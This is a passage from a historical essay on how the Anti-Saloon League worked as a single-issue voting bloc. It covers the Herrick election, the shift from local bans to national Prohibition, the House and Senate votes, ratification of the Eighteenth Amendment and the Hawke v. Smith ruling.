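These results support the League's reasoning, with some reservations. The effects are moderate, and the environmental one is small. The results also come from modern senators, while the League in its early years dealt mostly with state legislators, who also had party bosses to satisfy. But the method probably misses part of a bloc's influence, because a senator who obeys a strong minority throughout his term never changes his vote and so isn't counted as a flip-flopper.

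The model also suggests a use for the League's published records. If politicians can vote as they please early in a term and count on voters to forget, a pressure group can remind voters by printing those votes just before an election.

Scholars disagree about whether this kind of influence is good for democracy. The economists Besley and Coate argue that voters have weak control over secondary issues because each citizen has only one vote with which to judge a politician on everything. List and Sturm, who studied environmental policy under state governors, reply that single-issue voters restore some of that control. Bouton and colleagues agree, but they also find that politicians answer to a different minority on each issue, sometimes against the wishes of most voters, a pattern their title calls a tyranny.

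The League had a fair answer to this objection in its early years. Under local option, a minority might force the legislature to allow a vote, but it then had to win a local majority. The answer is much weaker for a statewide or national ban, which could close saloons in towns that had voted to keep them.

### The defeat of Governor Herrick

Ohio's election for governor in 1905 was the League's first big test. The League's quarrel with Governor Herrick began with the Brannock bill, a local option measure that would have let residential districts in cities vote out their saloons. Both houses of the legislature passed versions of it, but Herrick threatened a veto. He signed the bill after members of the conference committee adopted changes that he considered necessary to make it workable and fair. Democrats alleged that Senator Mark Hanna, Herrick's patron, had promised the brewers a friendly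 governor in 1903. Herrick had given the League part of what it wanted, but its leaders decided to treat him as an enemy.

He looked hard to beat. In 1903 he had won by the largest plurality in the state's history, and he had plenty of campaign money. Many churchgoers also liked him because he had vetoed a bill to legalize betting at racetracks.

The League first looked for a Republican to run against Herrick. Harding, then lieutenant governor, was among the hopefuls. But George B. Cox, the Republican boss of Cincinnati, controlled the party's convention, and it renominated Herrick. The League then backed the Democrat, John M. Pattison, an insurance company president and Methodist church trustee who supported temperance. It held more than 300 rallies against Herrick, whom it called "the champion of the murder mills", and shared the brewers' confidential letter with churchgoers on the last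 Sunday before the election.

Pattison won. *Ohio Governor Election Results 1901-1929* gives these totals for the two elections:

| Party | 1903 | 1905 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican (Herrick both times) | 475,560 | 430,617 | −44,943 |
| Democratic (Johnson, then Pattison) | 361,748 | 473,264 | +111,516 |
| Prohibition | 13,505 | 13,061 | −444 |
| Socialist | 13,467 | 17,795 | +4,328 |

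Republicans won every other state office that day, and the League's leaders took this as proof of their power. Wheeler boasted that "never again" would any party ignore "the protests of the church". The results for those offices are the best evidence for the League. Harris, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, won while Herrick lost by 42,647. If roughly the same people voted in both contests, at least 21,000 of them must have chosen a Republican for lieutenant governor and a Democrat for governor, so something had turned them against Herrick in particular.

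The Commoner (1905), the weekly paper of the Democratic leader William Jennings Bryan, listed other causes alongside the temperance vote. Voters were revolting against Cox and boss rule, and the Republican convention had refused to endorse railroad rate regulation, which the Democrats supported. Joseph Foraker, a Republican senator from Ohio, attributed the result to "local causes", chiefly the revolt against the bosses.

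Each of these explanations suited the people who gave it. Bryan wanted railroad regulation and had reason to stress the issue, while Foraker opposed it and had reason to dismiss it. The League's leaders wanted future governors to fear them.

There was clearly a wider movement against the Republican machine. Cincinnati, a wet city where the League had little support, elected a Democratic mayor by about 15,000 votes on the same day. In Pennsylvania, where bank scandals had discredited the Republican organization, a Democrat won the race for state treasurer by 50,000 votes. The vote totals in Ohio also suggest that much of Pattison's gain had nothing to do with the League. The Democrats gained about 66,500 more votes than Herrick lost. Most of those extra votes probably came from people who had stayed home in 1903, when the Democratic vote was unusually low.

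Railroad rates and boss rule do not easily explain why Herrick ran behind his own ticket, however. The railroad plank belonged to the whole party, and Cox's convention had nominated the other candidates too. Herrick may have suffered more than they did because he was the best known and Cox had backed him openly. But liquor was the issue on which he had a personal quarrel with the Anti-Saloon League, a large organization that was asking its followers to vote against him alone.

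Voters in 1905 could split their tickets over one issue. In Massachusetts, the Republican candidate for governor won by 23,000 votes and his running mate by only 3,042. The Commoner attributed the gap to the running mate's stand against tariff reform.

The Prohibition Party's total hardly changed, although liquor was the most heated subject of the campaign. Dry Republicans who were angry with Herrick evidently did not move to the third party, which is consistent with the League's advice to vote for Pattison.

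The League probably did defeat Herrick, but it needed a year when other grievances had made the race close. Herrick lost by 42,647, so the League had to switch a little over 21,000 votes, or about 4.5 percent of the number who had supported him in 1903. That is plausible for an organization with access to churches in every county. To overcome his 1903 margin, it would have had to switch nearly three times as many.

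The League's practical gains were modest. Pattison took office in January 1906 and died in June, and Harris, a Republican, became governor. Herrick's political career continued, contrary to Smithsonian magazine's account. He was the Republican nominee for the Senate in 1916, losing with 46 percent of the vote, and he served as US ambassador to France. But other politicians noticed his defeat, as the League had intended.

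Targeting Herrick also carried a risk. He had signed a local option law, and the League attacked him for weakening it. Politicians might conclude that they should never tamper with a League bill, but they might just as easily conclude that partial support earned them nothing and that they would do better to side with the brewers from the start. The League could be this severe with Herrick because it had a drier candidate to support.

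### A defeat in Indiana

Indiana's Republican governor, J. Frank Hanly, wanted a county option law. Many legislators had spoken for the dry side, but such bills never passed. According to masson.us' *Indiana Bicentennial*, Hanly called a special session with little other business, so legislators had to vote on the question openly. The law passed, and by late 1909, seventy of the state's ninety-two counties were dry.

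The Republicans then lost ground in the elections of 1908 and 1910, and in 1911 a Democratic majority in the legislature replaced county option with township option. This let a wet county seat vote to keep saloons that dry farmers elsewhere in the county could have closed under county option.

It is hard to say how many of those losses the liquor law caused. The Republicans did badly across much of the country in 1910, for reasons that had little to do with saloons. But the Democrats changed the law soon after taking control, presumably because they thought their voters wanted it changed. Many wets could ignore the League's campaigns before the law passed, but once their own saloons had closed, they had as much reason as the drys to vote on the issue, so *c* in the arithmetic was no longer small.

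The contest also weakened the League, whose method relied on voters who could credibly threaten to switch parties. In Indiana the Republicans had passed the dry law and the Democrats were ready to undo it, so a dry Republican unhappy with his party could no longer punish it without helping the wets.

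## Why did the League move from local bans to a constitutional amendment?

The League's early strategy was to win dry territory piece by piece, but each gain could be lost if control of the legislature changed. Drys in Indiana, for example, won county option and lost it within about three years. Dry areas also had wet neighbors, and liquor kept arriving by rail. For decades the Supreme Court limited what a state could do about these shipments. In November 1913 the League opened a campaign for a constitutional amendment that would apply nationwide.

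### From the ward to the state

Voters could close saloons in a ward or residential district, as in Ohio's Brannock bill, or in a larger unit such as a town or township, a county, or a whole state. The size of the unit mattered because it determined whose votes counted. For example, a town might have 4,000 voters, 60 percent of them wet, and the farms around it 8,000 voters, 60 percent of them dry. Under town option, the town keeps its saloons by 2,400 votes to 1,600. Under county option, the farmers vote too, and the drys win by 6,400 to 5,600.

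A legislator could support local option without saying whether he wanted saloons closed, since the bill only let voters decide. The League could publish his vote either way, and opposing the bill was awkward because the League could tell his constituents that he did not trust them.

Once a bill passed, the drys had to fight a series of small elections. Minnesota passed a county option law in 1915, and drys won 45 of the 56 county elections held under it, according to *The Cyclopedia of Temperance, Prohibition and Public Morals* (Pickett, Wilson and Smith, 1917), a Methodist reference work. Volunteers learned to canvass and get supporters to the polls, and their neighbors got used to voting on liquor as a separate question.

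Closing saloons also weakened the wets. They did much of their organizing in saloons, according to a research summary on Grantome, a database of federal grants. Once a town had closed its saloons, it no longer relied on the taxes they paid, so the wets lost one of their best arguments. The summary describes prohibition as "not so much the will of the majority as the careful creation of majorities."

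Statewide bans came in waves. The counts below come mainly from *Protecting the Public Welfare and Morals* (Roberts, 2001), a doctoral thesis on how state and federal rules shaped prohibition. Other counts differ slightly, partly because some laws took effect long after they passed.

| Date | Dry states | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1860s | 3 | Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont, after other states dropped the bans of the 1850s |
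| About 1890 | 7 | The same three, plus Iowa, Kansas and the two Dakotas |
| 1906 | 3 | Kansas, Maine and North Dakota |
| 1913 | 9 | Growth mainly in the South from 1907 |
| End of 1916 | 21 | Five states joined in 1914 and five in 1915 |
| 1919 | 33 | Just before national Prohibition began |

The drop between 1890 and 1906 explains why drys preferred to write bans into state constitutions. Henry Blair, a leader of the movement after the Civil War, complained that "the very next Legislature" could repeal a dry statute. But state constitutions were hard to amend. In Ohio in 1883, a dry amendment won by 82,214 votes among people who voted on it, but it failed because the state required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, and it fell 37,467 votes short.

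The League accepted whatever form of prohibition it could get. After voters in Arkansas, Iowa and New Hampshire rejected prohibition amendments to their state constitutions, the legislatures passed prohibition statutes within a year or two.

### Why did modest demands win more support?

The political scientist Ann-Marie Szymanski compares the League's campaigns with those of the 1880s in *Pathways to Prohibition* (2003). The earlier campaigners, led by the WCTU and the Prohibition Party, sought statewide constitutional bans from the start. They won in Kansas in 1880 and in a few other states, but of the seven states that held special elections on the question, only Iowa voted dry. Their opponents offered local option and high license fees as substitutes, hoping to satisfy moderates.

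The League made local option its own demand. Szymanski argues that this moderation, which she calls "local gradualism", was a main reason it did better. A man who drank beer at home, or who doubted that a state could enforce a ban, could still vote to close the saloon on his street. Volunteers could win local contests, and a defeat in one county did not end the work in the next. It also helped that legislatures had already handed much of their licensing power to localities, and that judges had come to accept this.

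Some of the difference between the two periods had other causes. Roberts notes that the depression of the 1890s and the rise of the Populists, a farmers' protest movement, drew attention away from drink just as the earlier wave collapsed. The revival began in the South, where the legislatures of Georgia, Alabama, North Carolina and Mississippi passed dry laws between August 1907 and February 1908. Many counties in those states had already voted dry, which fits Szymanski's argument. But Southern states had also stripped most Black men of the vote by then, so the electorate had changed too.

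Gradualism also meant that many of the people who helped the League close local saloons had never agreed to a national ban, and the League could not be sure they would support one.

### How did liquor get into dry states?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. In 1827 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not tax foreign goods while they remained in the package they arrived in, a rule known as the original package doctrine. At first the doctrine did little to hinder the drys. In 1847 the Court let New Hampshire apply its licensing law to an unopened barrel of gin from Boston because Congress had made no rule on the subject. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court upheld Kansas's right to close a brewery without paying the owner.

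The Supreme Court's decisions then turned against the dry states. George and Fred Bowman, wholesalers in Iowa, sued a railroad that had refused to bring them liquor, and in 1888 the Court ruled that Iowa could not forbid such shipments. Gus Leisy, a brewer from Keokuk, Iowa, had moved his brewing to Peoria, Illinois, and was shipping beer back to Keokuk to sell in unopened kegs and cases. A sheriff seized the stock and Leisy sued. In 1890 the Court ruled that Iowa could not stop those sales either unless Congress allowed it to.

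Dealers in Missouri used the same rule to sell liquor in Kansas through local agents. Kansas officials arrested agents for opening packages or letting customers drink on the premises, but defense lawyers got them released through the federal courts.

Later in 1890, Congress passed the Wilson Act, which applied a state's laws to liquor "upon arrival in such state", even in its original package. That stopped businesses like Leisy's, but the meaning of "arrival" was open to dispute. Iowa prosecuted a railroad worker named John Rhodes for moving a box of liquor about six feet, from a station platform to a warehouse. In 1898 the Supreme Court ruled that Iowa's law did not apply until the box reached the person it was addressed to. A customer in a dry state could therefore order whiskey by mail, and an express company would deliver it and collect the money.

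The League also used the federal liquor tax to catch sellers. Anyone who sold liquor had to pay the tax, so the League persuaded dry states to treat payment as evidence of intent to sell. In 1906 Congress required federal officials to give the names of people who had paid the tax to any state or locality that asked.

Woodward-Burns (2025), in *Rail Liquor*, argues that liquor shipped by rail pushed prohibitionists toward a national strategy. The South and West went dry first, but after the Civil War their lawmakers had built rail lines to the Midwestern cities where the big brewers and distillers worked. Trucks cannot explain the change, because most hauled beer only a few miles before the late 1910s. He also counts twenty-three dry amendments on interstate traffic and eleven on manufacture among those proposed in Congress between 1876 and 1914, so the early demand in Washington was mainly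 for protection against out-of-state shipments.

In 1913 Congress gave the dry states much of what they wanted by passing the Webb-Kenyon Act, which banned shipping liquor into a state if anyone involved meant to receive, possess, sell or use it in violation of that state's law. President Taft vetoed the act because he thought it unconstitutional, but Congress overrode him. Roberts believes the act encouraged more states to go dry because they could now enforce their bans. The ten new state bans of 1914 and 1915 are consistent with his view, although the League was also campaigning harder in those years.

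The act included no penalties, and it did not stop a household from ordering liquor for its own use if state law allowed that. The drys also could not be sure it would survive in court until the Supreme Court upheld it in January 1917. Weeks later, James Reed, a wet senator from Missouri, proposed banning all liquor shipments into any state with a prohibition law. He expected this to embarrass the drys, because many of their supporters still ordered liquor by mail. The League opposed the measure because it preferred to move gradually. Congress passed it anyway, and several more states then adopted bans.

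### Why did the League choose 1913?

The political scientist James Morone, whom Woodward-Burns cites, suggests that the drys sought a constitutional amendment because the Webb-Kenyon Act had passed. Two-thirds of both houses had just voted to override a president's veto of the act, and an amendment needed the same majorities in Congress. Many accounts, including Oxford University Press' teaching text *The Debate over the Eighteenth Amendment*, instead attribute the move to liquor leaking into dry areas from wet ones. That explanation fits the timing poorly, because the League announced its campaign only eight months after the act had closed the largest leak.

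The League's choice of amendment also suggests that it wanted more than to keep liquor out of dry states. In 1914 the House considered two plans. Martin Morrison, an Indiana Democrat, proposed to ban imports of liquor into any state, which would have let wet states go on making their own. Richard Hobson of Alabama proposed to ban the sale of liquor, and its manufacture for sale, throughout the country. According to Roberts, the League kept Morrison's plan in reserve but backed Hobson's.

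The League formally opened its campaign for a constitutional amendment at its twentieth-anniversary convention in Columbus on November 10–13, 1913, according to an account by its publisher, Ernest Cherrington, reproduced in the blog post *The Prohibition Movement is in Effect* (2013). On December 10, more than 4,000 League supporters marched to the Capitol, where Purley Baker handed the text of the amendment to Hobson and Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, according to Westerville History Museum's *The March to National Prohibition*. New Zealand Herald's *National Prohibition* (1913) reported that President Wilson received a delegation but would not commit himself, citing the state of public opinion.

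Liquor taxes had supplied about a third of federal revenue for several decades, so a national ban would have left a large hole in the budget. Drys had long argued that an income tax should replace the liquor tax. The Sixteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in February 1913, made this possible by letting Congress tax incomes freely.

Boudreaux and Pritchard, in *The Price of Prohibition*, make the income tax central to the whole story. They argue that politicians wanted both dry votes and money to spend, and could not afford a ban until they had another source of money. Their figures show how income and profits taxes grew, compared with customs duties and liquor taxes:

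| Year | Income and profits taxes | Customs and liquor taxes | Income and profits taxes as share of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | $35 million | $549 million | 6% |
| 1916 | $125 million | $461 million | 21% |
| 1917 | $360 million | $510 million | 41% |
| 1918 | $2,314 million | $624 million | 79% |

In 1913 the new income tax raised far too little to replace liquor taxes, though the prospect of more revenue later may have encouraged the League. The tax argument better explains the actions of Congress, which passed a huge wartime tax increase in October 1917 and proposed the Eighteenth Amendment two months later. But the war changed so much else at the same time that the tax figures alone cannot show why members voted for the amendment.

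One reason was the approaching 1920 census. Congress normally redistributes House seats after each census, and the cities, where wets were strongest, were growing fast. Seats based on the 1920 census would probably first be filled in the 1922 election, so the drys had four congressional elections before then to build a two-thirds majority. The danger was mainly in the House, since every state had two senators whatever its population. The historian Lisa McGirr accepts that fear of population change was one motive, but adds that reformers of the period were turning to the federal government on many issues, including finance and railroads.

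The drys had more time than they expected because Congress could not agree on how to redistribute House seats during the 1920s. *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment* (2023) describes the eventual compromise, which capped the size of the House and gave state legislatures more freedom in drawing districts. The cities did not get their extra seats until after the 1930 census.

The League's method may have mattered as much as either of these. The historian Jack Blocker, whom Roberts quotes, attributes a run of defeats in statewide votes between 1909 and 1913 to the League's shift from lobbying legislatures to fighting referendums, where its bloc had little leverage. If Congress sent an amendment to the state legislatures, no popular majority in New York or Illinois would have to approve it. This could explain why the League turned to an amendment, but it is an inference from the League's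 methods, and its leaders are not known to have given this reason in 1913.

### When does a group prefer an amendment to a statute?

Boudreaux and Pritchard (1993), in *Rewriting the Constitution*, offer a general theory. An amendment costs much more to win than a statute, but it is harder to repeal. A simple version of the choice goes as follows. Suppose a group values a law at *v* a year, and its opponents have a probability *r* of repealing it in any given year. The law will last 1/*r* years on average, so it is worth about *v*/*r*. If a statute costs *C*ₛ and has a repeal risk of *r*ₛ, and an amendment costs *C*ₐ and has a risk of *r*ₐ, the group should seek the amendment when

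*v*/*r*ₐ − *v*/*r*ₛ > *C*ₐ − *C*ₛ.

With a 10 percent yearly risk for the statute and 2 percent for the amendment, the average lifetimes are ten years and fifty. The amendment is worth seeking if forty more years of the law are worth more than the extra cost. (This ignores the fact that people value distant benefits less.)

Boudreaux and Pritchard expect the gap in risk to be widest in two situations. One is when opposition is weak now but likely to grow:

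| Opposition now | Opposition later | What the group should do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Pass a statute, which nobody will try to repeal |
| Strong | Strong | Expect defeat on an amendment, and perhaps on a statute |
| Weak | Strong | Seek an amendment while it can |
| Strong | Weak | Wait, then pass a statute |

The other is when a group finds it hard to stay organized, which they call having high "maintenance costs". A labor union can collect dues from the workers who benefit from its laws. But people who want a sober country enjoy the result whether or not they paid for the campaign, so many will leave the work to others. A group that expects to fall apart, like the Prohibitionists in their example, should lock in its gains while it is strong.

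The League's position in 1913 only partly matches the table's third row. Drys expected opposition to grow, because of the census and because a ban would turn indifferent drinkers into angry ones, as had apparently happened in Indiana. But opposition was already strong, because 39 of the 48 states were still wet and the brewers were well financed. The theory assumes a group has to accept the strength of its opposition, but the League planned to change it by electing drier legislators before the vote.

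Boudreaux and Pritchard's point about maintenance costs fits 1913 poorly. They describe Prohibitionists as a group that had come together "only temporarily", but the League was by then twenty years old, with salaried managers and thousands of monthly subscribers, and had gone a long way toward solving the problem of people who let others pay. Their point seems to fit the 1920s better, when supporters thought the battle was won and the League's ordinary income fell.

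Prohibition is also hard to use as a test. Boudreaux and Pritchard themselves say that no statute could have achieved what the Eighteenth Amendment did, because Congress lacked the power to ban brewing inside a state in peacetime. So the League never had a free choice between a national statute and an amendment. Its alternative was to keep winning state bans, with federal laws to keep out shipments. Legislatures could repeal these laws fairly easily, so the argument about durability still applies.

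The states provide a better test, because drys there could choose between a statute and a constitutional ban, and some state constitutions were harder to amend than others. Roberts analyzed which states adopted each kind of ban between 1907 and 1919. Where two successive legislatures had to approve an amendment, states were much less likely to adopt a constitutional ban and more likely to pass a statute or stay wet. Requiring an amendment to win a majority of everyone voting in the election had a similar effect. Both results are what the theory predicts when amendments are harder to pass.

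However, states that required more than a simple majority in the legislature were more likely to adopt constitutional bans, perhaps because few of them also required approval by two legislatures. Roberts also found that a state was more likely to go dry once its neighbors had. He suggests that dry neighbors made a ban cheaper to enforce.

An amendment would be harder to repeal than local bans, but it would give the drys less security than that suggests. Congress would still have to define "intoxicating" and pay for enforcement. A simple majority could change either decision, so the drys would need friendly majorities in every later Congress.

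## How did the Eighteenth Amendment pass Congress and the states?

Members had introduced prohibition amendments in almost every Congress since 1876, but no committee had sent one to the floor, according to Smithsonian magazine. Hobson's resolution reached a vote about a year after the League's supporters marched to the Capitol.

### The Hobson resolution

The House spent ten hours on the resolution on December 22, 1914. It would have banned making and transporting alcohol only "for sale", according to a newspaper report headed *Amendment Defeated*, so households could still have made their own beer or wine. Hobson added a clause that let the states share enforcement with Congress, to win over members who worried about states' rights.

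The House first rejected Morrison's milder plan by 213 votes to 41. It then voted 197 to 190 for Hobson's, 61 votes short of the 258 needed for two-thirds of those voting.

The vote on the Hobson resolution followed geography as much as party. The Commoner's *Record Vote on the Hobson Bill* (1915) lists every member by state, using a tally by a Methodist temperance society. Thirty state delegations favored the resolution, seventeen opposed it and Nebraska's split evenly. New York's members voted 31 to 3 against. Ohio's voted 11 to 6 against, although the League started there. All thirteen Indiana members voted no, three years after their state's legislature ended county option. Nearly two-thirds of the members who voted yes lived in towns of fewer than 10,000 people.

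The thirty dry delegations mattered because each state would count equally in ratification, whatever its population. In *Nation Leader of W. C. T. U. On the Victory*, the WCTU's national leader pointed out that three-quarters of the country's area, home to nearly sixty million people, had outlawed the saloon. That was about 60 percent of the population, so the dry territory was less densely populated than the wet.

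The defeat also gave the League recorded votes on national prohibition from almost every member of the House, which it had lacked before and could now show to their constituents.

### The elections of 1914 and 1916

The House voted on Hobson's resolution after the November 1914 election but before the newly elected members took their seats the following year. The League had campaigned hard in that election. According to the Westerville History Museum, Wheeler recalled that the League began 1914 with about 20,000 speakers, mostly volunteers, and later doubled its forces. Supporters sent Congress tens of thousands of letters, telegrams and petitions, and for a time the League's presses ran three shifts a day.

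The historian David Kyvig writes in *Repealing National Prohibition* (1979) that the drys gained seats in 1914, but the amendment did not come to a vote during the next two years. The League held it back until it could elect more dry members.

In 1916 the League sent out its 50,000 campaign workers and, Wheeler boasted, laid down "such a barrage as candidates for Congress had never seen before." He also recalled that the League's managers knew on election night that they had won, while the presidential race still depended on the count in California.

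Press reports after the election credited the drys with replacing ten wet congressmen in Indiana. Republicans did well there that year, so some of the wet Democrats would probably have lost anyway. Michigan, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota voted for statewide bans on the same day, but California's voters rejected a complete ban by about 100,000 votes.

Wheeler was writing ten years later and had a strong motive to credit the League, but some earlier evidence supports his account. In December 1916, almost four months before the United States entered the war, the House Judiciary Committee recommended a prohibition amendment to the outgoing House, as the Nevada Appeal reported at the time.

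### How did the war help?

The new Congress met in special session in April 1917 to declare war on Germany. Senator Sheppard introduced the amendment on April 4, two days before the declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 5* (2023).

The war gave the drys a practical argument. The country had to feed its army, its allies and its own people, and distillers and brewers used grain that could have made bread. In August 1917 Congress passed the Lever Food and Fuel Control Act, which banned the production of spirits for the rest of the war. The War Prohibition Act of November 1918 banned all drinks with more than 2.75 percent alcohol, including beer and wine, until the army had demobilized.

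Some people saw these laws as a way to bring in Prohibition early, but Kyvig thinks they mostly reflected real concern about the war. He is probably right about the first law, which Congress passed when food was a serious worry. The second is harder to explain that way, because it became law ten days after the armistice.

The war also helped the drys less directly. Defending civilian drinking was awkward while soldiers were risking their lives. And the federal government was taking control of so much else that states' rights seemed a weaker objection than it had in 1914.

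Hostility to Germany hurt beer most, because German-American families owned many of the big breweries. John Strange, a dry politician from Wisconsin, told audiences that the country had German enemies at home, and that "the most treacherous, the most menacing, are Pabst, Schlitz, Blatz and Miller." In Ohio's 1918 campaign for a statewide ban, a dry advertisement compared brewers to the Kaiser.

### The investigations of the brewers

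The League also used this mood against its opponents. During the war the Senate investigated the United States Brewers' Association for disloyalty, along with the National German-American Alliance, a civic organization that had spent much of the 1910s opposing prohibition. Wheeler had secretly started both inquiries. Senators William King and Wesley Jones introduced his resolutions, according to *From Temperance to Wheelerism*.

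Wheeler wrote to a colleague, "We are not willing it be known at present that we started the investigation." He was delighted with the newspaper coverage and thought the League could not have bought its equivalent for $50,000.

The hearings found that the Alliance's money came largely from brewers, and that beer money had secretly paid for the purchase of major newspapers in several cities. The attorney general of Texas had already sued seven breweries in January 1915 for illegally spending company money on elections. In March 1916 a federal grand jury had indicted a hundred Pennsylvania brewing companies and the Brewers' Association, according to Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*, which is hostile to the brewers because they opposed votes for women.

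The accusation that the brewers hid their political spending was fair. The accusation of disloyalty was much weaker, since a German-American could oppose Prohibition for the same reasons as anyone else. The League also hid its own part in the affair while it was exposing the brewers.

The hearings came too late to influence Congress. Smithsonian magazine dates their opening to September 27, 1918, nine months after Congress proposed the amendment and after fourteen states had ratified it. The hearings could have helped ratification only in the remaining states, although general hostility toward German brewers was already strong in 1917.

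### The votes in Congress

The Senate debated the amendment in the summer of 1917 and approved it on August 1 by 65 votes to 20. Democrats voted 36 to 12 in favor and Republicans 29 to 8.

According to Kyvig, the arguments in Congress were mostly old ones and changed few minds. The two sides argued about lost liquor taxes and the new income tax. Wets complained that the amendment would destroy the value of breweries and distilleries without compensation. Drys replied that owners would have a year after ratification to sell up, and that governments had long confiscated property that endangered the public. Henry Cabot Lodge, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, predicted that people would widely disobey the law and that the federal government would be unable to enforce it.

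The House took up the Senate's resolution in December. Its Judiciary Committee revised the text to make clear that the states could also enforce the ban. The committee declined to judge Prohibition on its merits and argued that so many states had passed dry laws that Congress ought to let the states decide. This gave hesitant members some political cover, much as local option had once done for state legislators. A congressman could vote yes and tell the wets at home that he had only sent the question to their legislature.

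The House debated the amendment for one day, December 17, 1917. Both sides predicted victory, and the wets did not concede until the clerk had reached the last few names, according to The Commoner's *Prohibition Amendment Submitted to States* (1918). The amendment passed 282 to 128. It needed a two-thirds majority, or 274 votes, so it would have failed if nine supporters had voted the other way.

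The table compares the two House votes. The Commoner gives the 1914 "no" vote as 189, but it counts only twelve of the thirteen Indiana Democrats it names. The table includes all thirteen, which gives the usual total of 190.

| | December 22, 1914 (for–against) | December 17, 1917 (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 114–142 | 141–64 |
| Republicans | 67–46 | 137–62 |
| Others | 16–2 | 4–2 |
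| Total | 197–190 | 282–128 |
| Needed to pass | 258 | 274 |

In 1914, about 45 percent of the Democrats who voted and 59 percent of the Republicans who voted supported the amendment. By 1917, support had risen to 69 percent in both parties. The League's policy of working with both parties had evidently succeeded, and neither party could blame the other for the result.

The House also had many more Republicans by 1917, and Republicans had been drier, but this accounts for little of the change. If each party had voted in the same proportions as in 1914, the 1917 House would have given the amendment about 215 votes, 59 short of what it needed. The rest of the gain came from drier members within each party. Some were new members and others had presumably changed their minds, but party totals don't show how much of the gain came from each group, or how much was due to the 1916 campaign rather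 than the war.

Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment to the states on December 18, 1917, when the Senate voted 47 to 8 to accept the House's changes to the text. Some accounts say that Congress passed it on August 1, 1917, but the Congressional Record's *Nation-Wide Prohibition* (1917), the official transcript for that day, shows that only the Senate had passed it then. Even careful sources get the date wrong. Kyvig gives December 22, and a Supreme Court opinion of 1920 gives December 3.

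### Why did the wets accept a time limit?

The Eighteenth Amendment was the first to include a deadline. It would lapse unless the states ratified it within seven years.

According to Kyvig, the idea of a ratification deadline came from Senate opponents who preferred to sabotage the amendment rather than attack it outright. Ratification needed thirty-six states, and twenty-six had some form of prohibition by then. The opponents assumed that ten more would not join within seven years. A deadline also suited senators who were afraid to vote against the League, since they could support the amendment and still hope it would fail.

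The wets' bet was a poor one even on its own terms. The number of dry states had grown from nine in 1913 to twenty-six, or about four a year. At that pace, ten more would have gone dry in less than three years. The wets must have thought that the remaining states, which included most of the big industrial ones, would be much harder to win.

Opponents of the amendment counted the states that had banned liquor, but a legislature could ratify even if its state had not. By late 1916 the drys were already listing wet states whose legislatures they expected to control. The ratification deadline also gave the League a date to work toward.

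### How did the states ratify so quickly?

Mississippi ratified first, on January 7, 1918, and fifteen states had ratified by the end of that year. Twenty-one more ratified between January 2 and January 16, 1919. Nebraska became the thirty-sixth on January 16, 394 days after Congress proposed the amendment. Its lower house voted 96 to 0. The acting secretary of state, Frank Polk, certified the result on January 29.

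Other legislatures continued to ratify the amendment after it had passed. Forty-four states had ratified by the end of January 1919, Pennsylvania followed in February, and New Jersey ratified in 1922. Only Connecticut and Rhode Island never did.

The legislative calendar explains much of the rush to ratify in January 1919. Most legislatures met only every other year, usually from January of odd-numbered years, so 1919 was their first chance to vote. Voters had elected most of those legislators in November 1918, when the public knew the amendment was coming. This weakens the later complaint that the drys rushed it through before the public could react, though many soldiers were still abroad during that election.

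Legislatures were also drier than the voters in some states, because rural areas had more seats than their population justified. Suppose half of a state's voters live in one large city, but the city elects only 25 of the 100 legislators. If 70 percent of city voters are wet and 60 percent of rural voters are dry, the state is 55 percent wet and the drys would lose a referendum. But if the rural dry majority is spread evenly, the drys can win all 75 rural seats.

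Missouri's legislature ratified the Eighteenth Amendment on January 16, 1919, although the state's voters had rejected statewide prohibition more than once, by wide margins. Missouri elected its legislature by counties, which reduced the weight of St. Louis. California's legislature had ratified three days earlier, even though voters there had also rejected prohibition repeatedly.

This does not mean that most of the country was against the amendment. Kyvig counts twenty-three states that voted on prohibition measures in the five years before ratification. Eighteen approved them, by majorities from 52 percent in Colorado to 76 percent in Wyoming. Only California and Missouri persistently rejected them by wide margins. Iowa and Vermont narrowly voted no, and Ohio voted no twice before it voted yes.

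These results are good evidence that closing saloons was popular, but weaker evidence of support for the national law that followed. Only about half of the twenty-six states with bans before 1920 were "bone-dry", meaning they banned alcoholic drinks completely. Many of the others allowed beer and wine, or let people order spirits by mail. A voter could support such a law without wanting a total ban across the country.

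### Ohio's referendum and *Hawke v. Smith*

Ohio was the one state where voters gave a direct verdict on the Eighteenth Amendment. In November 1918 opponents of national prohibition won a change to the state's constitution, by 508,282 votes to 315,030. It let voters review the legislature's ratification of any federal amendment. If 6 percent of voters signed a petition within ninety days, the ratification would take effect only if a majority approved it in a referendum. (Kyvig dates this vote to 1917, but the U.S. Supreme Court gives 1918.)

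Ohio's legislature ratified the amendment on January 7, 1919, by 20 to 12 in the senate and 85 to 29 in the house, with more than 70 percent of the voting legislators in favor. Wets filed their petition in March, and on November 4 Ohio voters rejected the amendment by 500,450 to 499,971, a margin of 479 votes.

George Hawke, a dry lawyer from Cincinnati, had already sued Harvey Smith, Ohio's secretary of state, to stop him from spending public money on the referendum. Ohio's courts refused, and Hawke appealed to the US Supreme Court. Wheeler was one of his lawyers. The case depended on the meaning of "legislatures" in Article V. The wets argued that the word covered a state's whole lawmaking power, which in Ohio included the voters, who could overturn ordinary laws by referendum. They relied on a 1916 case in which the Court had let Ohio's voters reject a law redrawing congressional districts.

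On June 1, 1920, the Court ruled unanimously for Hawke. Its reasoning ran as follows:

- Article V allows ratification only by state legislatures or conventions, as Congress chooses.
- When the Constitution was written, a "legislature" meant the representative body that made a state's laws. The framers used other words when they wanted the people to act directly, as in elections to the House.
- Ratification is not lawmaking. It only expresses the state's assent, and the power to give it comes from the federal Constitution. A state therefore cannot add a condition of its own.
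- The 1916 case did not apply, because drawing districts is lawmaking, and Congress had accepted referendums as part of that process.

The ruling affected the amendment's reputation more than the legal outcome. Forty-five states had ratified by the time Ohio voted, so wets would have had to overturn ten ratifications to bring the total below thirty-six. They hoped for referendums in other states, but courts in Maine and Oregon had refused to allow them, a bill for one had failed in California, and a petition in Washington state had too few signatures.

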